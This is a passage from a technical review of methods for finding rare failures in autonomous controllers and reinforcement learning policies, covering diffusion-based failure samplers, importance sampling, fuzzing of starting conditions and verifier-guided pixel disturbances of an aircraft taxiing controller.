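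None of the controllers in their experiments was learned. Three of the tests disturbed the observations of a rule-based car at an intersection, a hand-designed lunar lander controller and an automatic system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The F-16 test altered six readings at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers per run.

Delecki and colleagues also ran very large Monte Carlo simulations to find out what the true failures looked like. They simulated the lander 2 billion times, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, and it failed about once in 1.8 million runs. DiFS was limited to 100,000 simulations, in which random sampling would have had only about a 5% chance of finding a failure.

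After training, 67% of the lander sequences from DiFS caused a failure, compared with 91% for AST and none for the cross-entropy method. But nearly all the failures AST found were of one kind. Its coverage, the share of true failures with at least one generated failure nearby, was 0.03, compared with 0.88 for DiFS.

On the F-16, DiFS had a failure rate of 69% and a coverage of 0.98. AST averaged a failure rate of 41% over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so its failure rate seems to have been close to 100% in some repetitions and close to zero in others.

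The lander failures fell into two groups, in which the errors in position and orientation resembled constant offsets that made the lander drift, even though the noise model draws a fresh error at every step. The average of 200 independent errors is more than 0.35 standard deviations from zero about once in 1.7 million runs, which happens to be close to the lander's failure rate. If an average that large were enough to cause a crash, and a quarter of the error variance came from a fixed offset, the lander would fail in almost half of all runs. So the failures that DiFS finds may be the right ones to investigate even when their estimated probability is far too low.

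### Collisions at an intersection

DiFS learns failures for one fixed starting situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an intersection where two cars start at random positions and speeds. The diffusion model receives the starting situation as an extra input. The tested car follows fixed driving rules rather than a learned policy, and it makes 23 observations of the other car, each with errors in position and velocity.

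They trained a separate model for each road from which the other car could arrive:

| Other car arrives from | Monte Carlo runs | Failure rate, Monte Carlo | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | no failures |
| North | 2.5 million | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
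| West | 50 million | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The 21.34% applies only to cars arriving from the south, where the diffusion model produced collisions about 147,000 times as often as random noise. For cars from the north, it produced them only about six times as often as random noise after 90 hours of training, and less often than the cross-entropy method. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a trade-off in which a sampler that covers many kinds of failure also produces more safe sequences. The other car's behaviour and the tested car's destination are also random, so the same sensor errors may cause a collision in one run and not in another.

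The failure rates are also not estimates for a real sensor, because Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of failures. If the variance they give, 1/0.15, is in the simulator's units of length, the standard deviation is about 2.6 units, while a lane is only 0.04 units wide.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses a failure sampler of this kind into a smaller model and uses that model to help a car plan around possible collisions.

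### A commercial truck

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST and DiFS to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner uses rules and numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned policy either, but it is much harder to break than the simple driving models in earlier tests. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the tester adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position.

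Monte Carlo simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple driving model crashed in 40.1% of its runs. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS caused one in 3.1% (nine runs). Four of those nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and Warner and colleagues count the other five as planner failures.

The collisions from DiFS were far more likely, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491 compared with −2,870 for AST. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, so its search stopped well short of its goal. For example, it pushed the errors to the right before the collision, although only a bias to the left was needed.

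The search settings affect this result. In preliminary tests, raising the penalty for a safe run from 1,000 to 10,000 increased AST's collision rate from 72% to 96% but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,124 to −5,360. A tester who tunes the search for the highest collision rate may therefore find very implausible collisions.

Warner and colleagues then grouped 300 AST failures by their main patterns and obtained three typical noise sequences, which again caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Three sequences are easier to investigate than hundreds of separate crashes, but they describe only the narrow set of failures that AST had found.

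They did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. Their noise model uses the largest errors the specification allows, and they argue that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. This does not follow if real errors last longer than simulated ones, because a small steady offset can be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out. Larger errors are also not always worse, since the drone policy did better when its testers added noise.

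*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. It trains a diffusion model on simulated examples of inputs and the behaviour they cause, and steers it with a second network that predicts how close a run is to failure. The researchers tested it on vehicle models without learned policies, and varied control inputs such as throttle and brake instead of observation noise.

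For one requirement on a line of five cars, DiffTilt found a violation in 10 to 18 simulations on average, while an existing tool, FReaK, needed 110.5. These counts exclude the 4,000 training examples. On a model of an automatic gearbox, DiffTilt found no violations of three of the ten requirements, while FReaK found violations of all ten. Two of the three concern gear changes, where many different inputs give the same robustness value, so differences in robustness can't guide the second network.

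### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling estimates a system's failure probability by drawing noise x from a distribution q that favours failures. Each failed run gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original noise distribution, and each safe run gets zero. The average over all runs is the estimate. Without the weights, the estimate would be too high, because failures are more common under q than under p.

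One type of crash in the braking example happens when the first reading is at least 6 m too long, which has a probability of 0.135%. Monte Carlo simulation needs about 74,000 runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%. If the tester centres the first error on 6 m instead of zero, half of the runs crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.011 or less. About 340 runs then give the same precision.

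A whole run requires a good q at every step, and the weights multiply:

w = p(x₁)/q(x₁) × p(x₂)/q(x₂) × … × p(xₜ)/q(xₜ).

Over a long run, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer therefore train a network that chooses q from the current state, for example to push a pendulum further in the direction it already leans. Their method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on four test systems.

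In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) use a normalizing flow, a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one and can also run in reverse. They train it on the outcomes of simulations, such as a car's final position and speed, and search for failures in the simple distribution, where they are easier to reach. They tested the F-16's ground collision avoidance system and a racing car that drifts around a corner. Neither controller is learned, and the F-16 test varied the aircraft's starting state instead of its observations.

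For the racing car, the best version of the method underestimated the failure probability of 0.62% by 4%, while the same search without the flow underestimated it by 96%. For the F-16, the estimate was 61% below the true probability of 0.43%, and the search without the flow missed essentially all of it.

Plain Monte Carlo would have estimated the failure probability better with the same simulations. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million runs, which should include about 4,300 failures. Counting those failures would give a relative standard error of about 1.5%. The flow is more useful when the definition of failure changes often, because the tester can search it again without new simulations. However, the search returns outcomes, not sequences of disturbances, so an engineer cannot replay a failure directly.

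### Using failures to improve learned policies

He and colleagues apply similar sampling to learned policies, including one that makes a four-legged robot walk and another that controls a robot arm. They vary the terrain and the forces on the arm, not the observations. A small network learns from earlier runs which conditions are likely to cause failure, and the next round of training uses those conditions more often. The network's score ranks conditions by risk but is not a probability of failure.

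Choosing conditions this way makes dangerous ones too common in the training data. He and colleagues partly correct for this by resampling the examples with weights P/q, where P is an example's original probability and q is the probability with which they selected it. Resampling cannot add conditions that they never selected.

For walking and for handling objects, the resulting systems failed 59–67% less often than the original policies. But focusing on failures can make a policy worse in ordinary conditions. In a simple classification experiment, He and colleagues gave a network a wider range of difficult examples and fewer ordinary ones. Its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 77.2% on difficult cases but fell from 92.4% to 70.8% on ordinary ones. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the original policy and, for most of their robots, switch to the retrained one only when the predicted risk is high.

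## What do searches over starting conditions find in deep reinforcement learning policies?

A learned policy can fail even when every reading it receives is correct, because it starts in a situation it handles badly. Software-testing researchers search for such situations by changing only how a run begins, such as a car's position or the shape of the ground. They usually leave the policy and the simulator alone until the run ends.

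In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) search over starting conditions because altering one image halfway through a drive breaks its continuity with the images around it, so a resulting crash may reveal little about real driving. They count crashes rather than odd decisions because a single bad decision rarely causes a crash. They forced a driving policy to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 simulated ten-second drives. Changing one frame in 100 caused no collisions, and changing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives.

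### How MDPFuzz works

The name combines the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a policy acting in an environment, with fuzzing, which tests software on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. MDPFuzz works as follows:

1. Draw starting states at random for two hours and put them in a pool.
2. Estimate the sensitivity of each start. To do this, change the start slightly, run the policy from both versions, and divide the difference in total reward by the size of the change.
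3. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and mutate it by adding small random changes.
4. Check that the mutated start is allowed, and run the policy from it.
5. If the run crashes, record the start as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run from the original start, or if it passed through an unusual sequence of states.
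6. Repeat from step 3 until 12 hours have passed.

Low reward serves as a sign that a crash is near, much like a low robustness value. To judge whether a sequence is unusual, MDPFuzz fits two probability models to the states it has seen, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. The density of a run is then

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. A run counts as unusual, or "fresh", if the product is below a threshold such as 0.01.

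On average, MDPFuzz found 162 crashes among about 3,500 mutated starts for a driving policy in CARLA, and 136 among about 161,500 for a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. It found fewer crashes without the freshness rule, which Pang and colleagues took as strong evidence that the rule helps.

### The simpler version does better

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) reports serious errors in the published MDPFuzz code. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The stored states changed during each run, so the search mutated final states, some of which were already failures. The version without the freshness rule existed for only one of the test systems, and it was slowed down by calculating densities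 it didn't use.

After they repaired the code, the version without freshness found more failures than the version with it in three of four systems. They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 runs on seven systems. The version without freshness found at least as many failures on all seven, including 175% more for ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Calculating freshness more than doubled the running time on every system except CARLA. Trying 20 combinations of settings did not make freshness useful.

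One likely reason is that nearly all the densities were either close to zero or enormous, as a product of many ratios tends to be. For example, 100 ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and 100 ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000. Small errors in the fitted models can therefore change whether a run counts as fresh.

Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven systems. They tied with random testing on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and colleagues ran that policy from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that its failures were concentrated in certain areas, which should have favoured a guided search. This result matters because testers need guidance most for policies that rarely fail.

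### A genetic search over whole runs

A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply one to whole runs, each written as a list of states and actions. Their method, STARLA, begins with 1,500 random runs and favours those that

- earn little reward;
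- visit states that a classifier associates with failure;
- contain close decisions, in which the policy only slightly preferred its chosen action to the next best.

STARLA searches over more than starting conditions, because it also combines and mutates runs. It combines two runs by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other at a point where the policy expects roughly the same future reward from each action in both runs. It mutates a run by slightly changing a state partway through, such as the angle of a pole, and letting the policy continue from there.

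A run spliced together in this way might never occur, so Zolfagharian and colleagues replay the final candidates. If the policy's action differs from the recorded one, they give the policy the recorded state instead of the true state, and discard the run only if the action still differs. Some of the failures they count may therefore depend on a small observation error.

In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found 2,367 failing runs on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of runs. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it found 466, compared with 390. But the policies failed in about 33% of random runs in Cart Pole and 13% in Mountain Car, so the experiment does not show that STARLA can find rare failures.

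### Trying the hardest tasks first

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested policies that fail in fewer than 1% of runs. Reward can be useless for finding such rare failures. In their version of Cart Pole, every successful run earns 500 points, so a near miss scores the same as an easy success. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), relies on the tester's judgement of which starts are hardest. It also spreads the tests evenly, in case the policy fails from other starts.

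PRT chooses each new start one coordinate at a time, aiming for the value farthest from those already tested. Suppose a coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value 0.5 is only 0.2 from the nearest test, while 1 is 0.3 away, so PRT picks a value at or near 1. It then considers only the earlier tests with similar values for that coordinate and repeats the process for the next coordinate.

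This procedure favours starting conditions at the edges of the range, where balancing a pole is hardest. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be at rest near the bottom of the valley, which is in the middle of the range, so a simple formula swaps the edges and the centre to make the procedure favour the middle.

Lin and colleagues compared PRT with several other methods, including CureFuzz, which favours starts that differ from earlier ones, and QD, which looks for failures with varied behaviour. They counted the runs each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot with 47 starting coordinates.

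| Environment | Failures in 100,000 random starts | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

PRT needed 58–87% fewer runs than random testing. In Cart Pole, where the reward does not help guide the search, the three reward-guided methods needed several times as many runs as random testing. On Humanoid, PRT's results did not differ statistically significantly from those of CureFuzz or QD. MDPFuzz ran on Humanoid without its freshness rule, which would have taken about 553 seconds per start.

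MDPFuzz did best in Mountain Car, where starts with low rewards surround the failures. However, its count of 96 runs excludes the 2,000 successful runs that Lin and colleagues gave it as preparation. At a failure rate of 0.056%, 2,000 random starts have about a 67% chance of including a failure, so the preparation alone would often have found one.

PRT depends on the tester guessing well where a policy will fail. The Mountain Car failures lay to one side of the predicted spot, which is partly why PRT needed 444 runs. But in further tests, policies trained with different algorithms often failed in the same areas of an environment, close to where the task looked hardest. They also failed at scattered points elsewhere, which PRT can find only through its even coverage.

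### Many failures or one failure many times?

The method that finds the most failures may not be the one that finds the first failure soonest. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most failures. It found 11,945 for a two-legged walking robot, compared with 8,026 for random testing, and 291 in CARLA, compared with 157 for random testing. In Mountain Car it found only slightly more than random testing, 5,861 compared with 5,731.

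These totals count failures as separate if their starting conditions differ even slightly, so a search can score highly by finding the same weakness repeatedly. Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by how the car behaved and found two groups among the failures from MDPFuzz and about six among those from random testing.

Failures recorded during training can also inflate the failure count. *INDAGO*, the tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), trains a classifier to predict which starts will fail, then searches for starts that the classifier scores highly. The search can begin from failures that occurred while the policy was still learning. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran roughly 118 such starts for a car-parking policy, and the finished policy succeeded in 71 of them. A search that begins from recorded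 failures may also return those same failures.

Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures of the finished policy. Their method, DreamTest, trains a world model, a network that predicts how a run will unfold, and uses it to choose which starts to simulate. With 50 simulations of the parking task, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best competing search and 0.5 for random testing. These counts can include near-duplicates, because a failure counts as new even if its start differs from a recorded one only in the fourth decimal place. However, DreamTest also found the widest variety of failures in almost every grouping by behaviour.

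### Starts from which no policy could succeed

A car that starts 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s will hit it whatever the policy does, because the car needs 25 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Pang and colleagues therefore call a crash a bug only if an optimal policy could have avoided it. Nobody has an optimal policy for a complicated simulator, so testers need other ways to exclude starts that make a crash unavoidable.

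Pang and colleagues restrict the starting conditions in advance. In CARLA, the tested car begins at rest and the other vehicles will not cause a crash, so staying still is always safe. For the walking robot, they put flat ground between obstacles, which makes a successful walk plausible but does not prove that one exists.

Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest starts in their ranges were solvable. For the three environments whose ranges they had changed, they also provided separate policies for verifying that each failure was avoidable.

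Kang and colleagues run a second, more reliable policy from every failing start and count the failure only if that policy succeeds. A success proves that the start was solvable, but the second policy may also fail from solvable starts. In CARLA, it fails from 2.5% of random starts, while the tested policy fails from 7.2%. If the tested policy fails from all the starts where the second one does, this check discards about a third of the tested policy's failures, possibly including the hardest solvable cases.

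Another test, which needs no second policy, looks for cases where a policy succeeds from one start but fails from an easier one, so the failure must have been avoidable. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this method, which is by Eniser and colleagues. *Gimitest* (2026) reports more than 100 such failures in Cart Pole, where it treats a start with a smaller pole angle as easier. But a smaller angle is not always easier. If a pole leans left while swinging right, setting it upright without changing the swing makes it fall to the right sooner.

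Even in simple environments, researchers disagree about which starting conditions are valid and what counts as a failure. In Mountain Car, Kang and colleagues treat a start at rest at the bottom of the valley as invalid, while Lin and colleagues treat almost the same start as the hardest solvable one. In Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues count a failure only when the cart leaves the track, while Lin and colleagues also count a fallen pole.

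Even when the start is solvable, a failure may not be the policy's fault if the search can change states later in the run. Many of STARLA's failures pass through a state with the cart near the right edge and the pole leaning sharply right. The policy then has to push right to save the pole, which takes the cart off the track. The policy is at fault if its own actions led to that state, but may not be if a mutation created it.

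### Failing starts without probabilities

Unlike likelihood-weighted noise search, these methods do not estimate how likely a failure is. Suppose a lander starts with a push whose horizontal and vertical components are each between −1,000 and 1,000, and its policy fails whenever both exceed 900. If all pushes in the range are equally likely, the failure rate is 0.25%. If the components are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 300, the rate is about 1.8 in a million. A search could return the same failing starts in both cases, although failure is more than 1,000 times as likely in the first. PRT would test such corners early, even if real landers almost never start there.

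As with noise searches, the share of tests that fail doesn't measure how often the policy will fail in use. For the same walking-robot policy, 3.3% of MDPFuzz's tests failed, compared with 1.8% of random tests. Even the random figure matches the failure rate in use only if the random starts are as varied as those the robot will meet and occur as often.

Repairs are also hard to judge without knowing how likely each failure is. Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the failures they had found, and a new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139. The risk may not have fallen by the same 79%, because the remaining crashes could be the most likely ones.

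A tester who knows how often different starts occur can rank the failures afterwards by how likely their starts are. Estimating a failure rate from them is harder, because importance sampling requires the probability with which the search chose each start, and in MDPFuzz that probability depends on the whole history of the pool. The simplest alternative is Monte Carlo simulation from realistic starts, which requires many runs when failures are rare.

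## How did small pixel changes steer a taxiing aircraft off course?

The searches described so far choose a small set of numbers, such as sensor errors or a starting position, but an image has many more values to choose. The taxi controller that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer tested in 2020 reads a 128-pixel image once per second. Even if each pixel could only brighten or darken by one fixed amount, there would be 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) ways to disturb a single image, and steering the aircraft off the taxiway takes a sequence of disturbed images.

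Julian and colleagues simplified the search to choosing one signed number per image. The number's magnitude, δ, is the most that any pixel may change. A neural network verifier then computes the disturbance within that bound that most increases the rudder command if the sign is positive, which turns the aircraft left, or most decreases it if the sign is negative, which turns the aircraft right.

### Finding the most harmful image

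The verifier was Marabou, a program that answers yes-or-no questions about a network. Here the question is whether any disturbance that changes each pixel by at most δ raises the output by at least ε. Marabou either returns such a disturbance or proves that none exists.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how a later version does this. The program turns the network into linear equations plus one constraint for each ReLU unit, which either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once the program has assumed one of these two cases for every unit, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. The taxi network's 32 units allow about 4.3 billion combinations of cases. Marabou avoids trying them all by calculating bounds on each unit's input and skipping the combinations those bounds rule out.

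A yes-or-no answer does not give the largest possible change, so Julian and colleagues ask many questions in parallel:

1. Start with a range that must contain the largest change, from zero to some upper limit. If no limit is known, raise it until Marabou proves that a change of that size is impossible.
2. Spread N values evenly across the range and run Marabou on all of them at once.
3. Move the bottom of the range up to the largest value for which Marabou found a disturbance, and the top down to the smallest value it proved impossible.
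4. Repeat until the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and keep the disturbance that belongs to the bottom of the range.

The search used ten queries at a time and a tolerance of 0.003 in the rudder command, which is the effect of misjudging the aircraft's position by 0.2 m. In an invented example, the upper limit is 0.33 and the true largest change is 0.10. The first round tests 0.03, 0.06 and so on up to 0.30, and leaves a range from 0.09 to 0.12. The second round narrows it to between 0.098 and 0.101, which is within the tolerance. Halving the range with one query at a time would need seven queries instead of 20, but it would take seven rounds instead of two.

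### Searching for a sequence

Julian and colleagues combined Marabou with two search algorithms. The first, Monte Carlo tree search, starts near the centre of the taxiway and builds a tree of the states it has visited. In state s, it chooses among the disturbances it has already tried by taking the one, a, with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average total reward after using disturbance a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search tried a there. The second term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. To estimate the value of a new state, the algorithm normally simulates a random run from it. Julian and colleagues saved time by computing a set of such runs in advance and interpolating between them.

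The second algorithm, deep Q-learning, trains a neural network to estimate Q for any state, so what it learns in one position helps it choose in nearby ones. Its training runs began up to 5 m from the centreline with headings up to 20° off. It produces a policy for disturbing the images from any of those starts, whereas the tree applies to only one start. On the same desktop computer, tree search took 1 to 6 hours and deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours.

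For each image, both algorithms chose from a short list of bounds, evenly spaced from −δmax to +δmax. With two choices, every disturbance has full strength and only the direction varies. A third choice leaves the image unchanged, and larger sets include weaker disturbances.

| Search | Choices per image | δmax | Images until failure | Mean δ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.020 | no failure | – | – |
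| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| Tree search | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.031 | −213.9 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.035 | −197.2 |
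| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | 0.033 | −252.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | 0.032 | −166.7 |

With two choices, the first failure appears between bounds of 0.027 and 0.028, or about seven grey levels. At 0.040, about ten grey levels, the aircraft leaves the taxiway after 11 images, or about 55 m of travel. In 400 ordinary runs, the same controller never strayed much more than 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

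Finding no failure at 0.027 does not prove that the controller is safe at that bound. Marabou's proofs cover one image at a time, and the tree search that links the images samples only some of the possible sequences. As Lee and colleagues note, this type of search is certain to reach the best answer only as the number of simulations grows without limit.

Julian and colleagues also tried tree search without Marabou. For each image, they generated 5,000 random disturbances and kept the one that changed the output most, which took about as long as running Marabou. With a bound of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline. Marabou's disturbances had the same limited effect at a bound of only 0.020.

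Random patterns do badly because the effects of most of their pixel changes cancel out. If the network responded equally strongly to all 128 pixels, the most harmful of 5,000 patterns drawn uniformly at random from within the bound would move the output only about a fifth as far as the most harmful possible pattern.

Julian and colleagues take the result as evidence that tools like Marabou are important when there are many pixels. But random sampling is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include attacks that follow the network's gradient (how the output changes with each pixel). Like Marabou, these attacks need the network's weights, but they usually take much less computation and might have worked almost as well on such a small network.

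### Swinging off the taxiway

At a bound of 0.040, the search can push the aircraft off the left side simply by raising the network's output in every image. At 0.035, a constant push to the left is not enough, so the tree search turned the aircraft right first, then sharply left and off the taxiway. With six choices, it found a longer version in which the aircraft swings back and forth across the centreline, further each time. Runs end once the aircraft is 200 m down the taxiway, but this one covered about 230 m over 46 images because the aircraft was weaving.

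The steering law helps explain why swinging works. If the controller were otherwise accurate, a constant rudder error of 0.12 would make the aircraft settle 8 m from the centreline, still on the taxiway. But an aircraft turning back from the right crosses the centreline at an angle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses a later version of the same taxi task, models the sideways speed as 5 sin θ metres per second. At a heading of 20°, the aircraft moves another 1.7 m left between images, even before a new disturbance takes effect.

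Testing images one at a time would miss this failure. The first disturbances steer the aircraft away from the side where it eventually leaves the taxiway, so a tester who judged each disturbance by its immediate effect would reject them.

The disturbed images also suggest that the network is vulnerable because it relies on the lines along the taxiway's edges. Julian and colleagues reconstructed full-size pictures that would shrink to the disturbed ones. Many different pictures shrink to the same 128 values, so the researchers made theirs by brightening or darkening regions of the original. In these reconstructions, the edge lines had become so dark that they were hard to see.

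The most effective disturbances came at the 14th and 15th time steps, when the aircraft was crossing the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Pixel changes within the same bound moved the rudder command much further there than in earlier images. To check whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues ran the same disturbance policy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the taxiway's edge when it crossed the centreline between dashes, but otherwise stayed on the taxiway.

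This follow-up is the most useful part of the experiment because it explains one strange sequence of images in a way that an engineer can test further and act on, for example by adding more training images taken in the gaps. The weakness may also matter in ordinary driving, because the camera sees less of the line in a gap. The experiment does not show whether it does, since every failure used deliberately harmful patterns that a camera would almost never produce by chance. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver assistance systems in closed loop, applies more recognisable changes such as blur, defocus and weather overlays.

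### Which failure is the most likely?

Stress testing aims to find the most likely failure. By the published log-likelihoods, that is the 11-image failure at a bound of 0.040. Its log-likelihood is −98.1, compared with −125.8 for the 26-image failure at 0.028, which makes it about a trillion times as likely, but this ranking depends on the unit used to measure brightness.

The published figures for two choices fit a simple formula, in which each image contributes

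−0.919 − ½ (δ / 0.01)².

The first term is the logarithm of 1/√(2π), the constant that makes the area under a normal curve equal 1 when the standard deviation is 1. The second is the exponent of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. That curve is 100 times as narrow, so it must be 100 times as high to keep the same area. This adds the logarithm of 100, or 4.605, for every image.

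The published figures are therefore correct if brightness runs from 0 to 100, where the standard deviation is 1, but the paper describes pixel values as running from 0 to 1. The table below recalculates the four failures found with two choices. These conversions are not in the paper.

| Failure | Brightness from 0 to 100 (as published) | Brightness from 0 to 255 | Brightness from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
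| 26 images at 0.028 | −125.8 | −150.2 | −6.1 |
| 24 images at 0.029 | −123.0 | −145.4 | −12.5 |
| 21 images at 0.035 | −147.9 | −167.6 | −51.2 |
| 11 images at 0.040 | −98.1 | −108.4 | −47.5 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the order reverses, and the 26-image failure becomes almost a billion billion times as likely as the 11-image one, even though the aircraft and the images are the same.

This happens because p is a density, a probability per unit of brightness. The score for a run of 26 images is the product of 26 densities, while the score for a run of 11 is the product of 11. If two runs have the same length, changing the unit multiplies both scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If the lengths differ, the factors differ too, and the ranking can change.

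*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) describes the same problem in software for statistical models. One example program draws a person's height from a distribution centred on 1.7 m and then, with probability one half, takes into account a measurement of 2.0 m. It estimates an average height of about 1.81 m, but the same program written in centimetres estimates about 170 cm. The results differ because only the runs that use the measurement are weighted by a density, so the program adds quantities in different units.

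The unit also affects which failures score highest, because the search uses the log-likelihood as its reward. On the scale from 0 to 100, every image lowers the total reward by at least 0.919, so shorter failures tend to score higher. On the scale from 0 to 1, an undisturbed image adds 3.7 to the reward, so the search can improve its score by delaying the failure.

This dependence on units also weakens a common argument for adaptive stress testing. Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure is useful partly because its likelihood is an upper bound for all other failures. When likelihoods are densities and runs differ in length, changing the units can change which failure is most likely, so the bound no longer refers to the same event.

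### Comparing failures of different lengths

The simplest remedy is to give every run the same number of images. If a run fails early, the tester fills the remaining places with undisturbed images, which are the most likely continuation. The constants are then the same for every run and cancel, so the comparison depends only on the sums of the squared terms. Those sums are −88.0 for the 11-image failure and −101.9 for the 26-image one, which makes the shorter failure about a million times as likely, whatever unit is used. Adding these images is a convention, though, because what happens after the aircraft leaves the taxiway is irrelevant to the failure.

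Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, avoid units by penalizing each disturbance by its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The 11-image failure then has a penalty of 44.0 and the 26-image failure has a penalty of 72.8. These penalties can't be read as likelihoods.

Jacobs replaces densities with the probability that a value falls in a small interval. A probability has no unit, so changing the scale doesn't affect it as long as the width of the interval changes too. With intervals 0.001 wide on the scale from 0 to 1, the log-probabilities are about −123 for the 11-image failure and −186 for the 26-image one. But the comparison now depends on the width, because each extra image multiplies the probability by another small number. As the intervals shrink towards zero, the shortest failure eventually becomes the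 most likely, however large its disturbances are.

All three remedies rank the 11-image failure first, but none of them gives the total probability of leaving the taxiway within a fixed period. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sample from the whole set of failures instead of searching for a single best one. In one of their tests, a neural network is trying to balance a pendulum in 5-second runs with steps of 0.1 seconds, so every run's likelihood has the same number of factors. Their method needs the simulator's derivatives, which X-Plane 11 does not supply, but the importance sampling that Delecki and colleagues later developed needs only simulation runs.

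For the taxi controller, either method would first need a disturbance model that covers whole images, not just the largest change to any pixel. Assuming the most harmful image every time would greatly overstate the risk from ordinary noise.

### Does the search lose anything by using the most harmful image?

Marabou considers only the current image, so it could miss a less harmful disturbance that leads to a more likely failure later. In this experiment, that would not happen if the search could choose any bound.

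Suppose a failure includes an image in which the largest pixel change is 0.03 and the rudder command rises by 0.05. The most harmful image within a bound of 0.03 must raise the command by at least 0.05. The largest possible rise shrinks smoothly to zero as the bound does, so it is exactly 0.05 at some bound no greater than 0.03. The most harmful image at that bound produces the same command, so the aircraft moves in the same way, and that bound is at least as likely as 0.03. Replacing every image this way turns any failure into one that uses only Marabou's disturbances and is at least as likely as the original.

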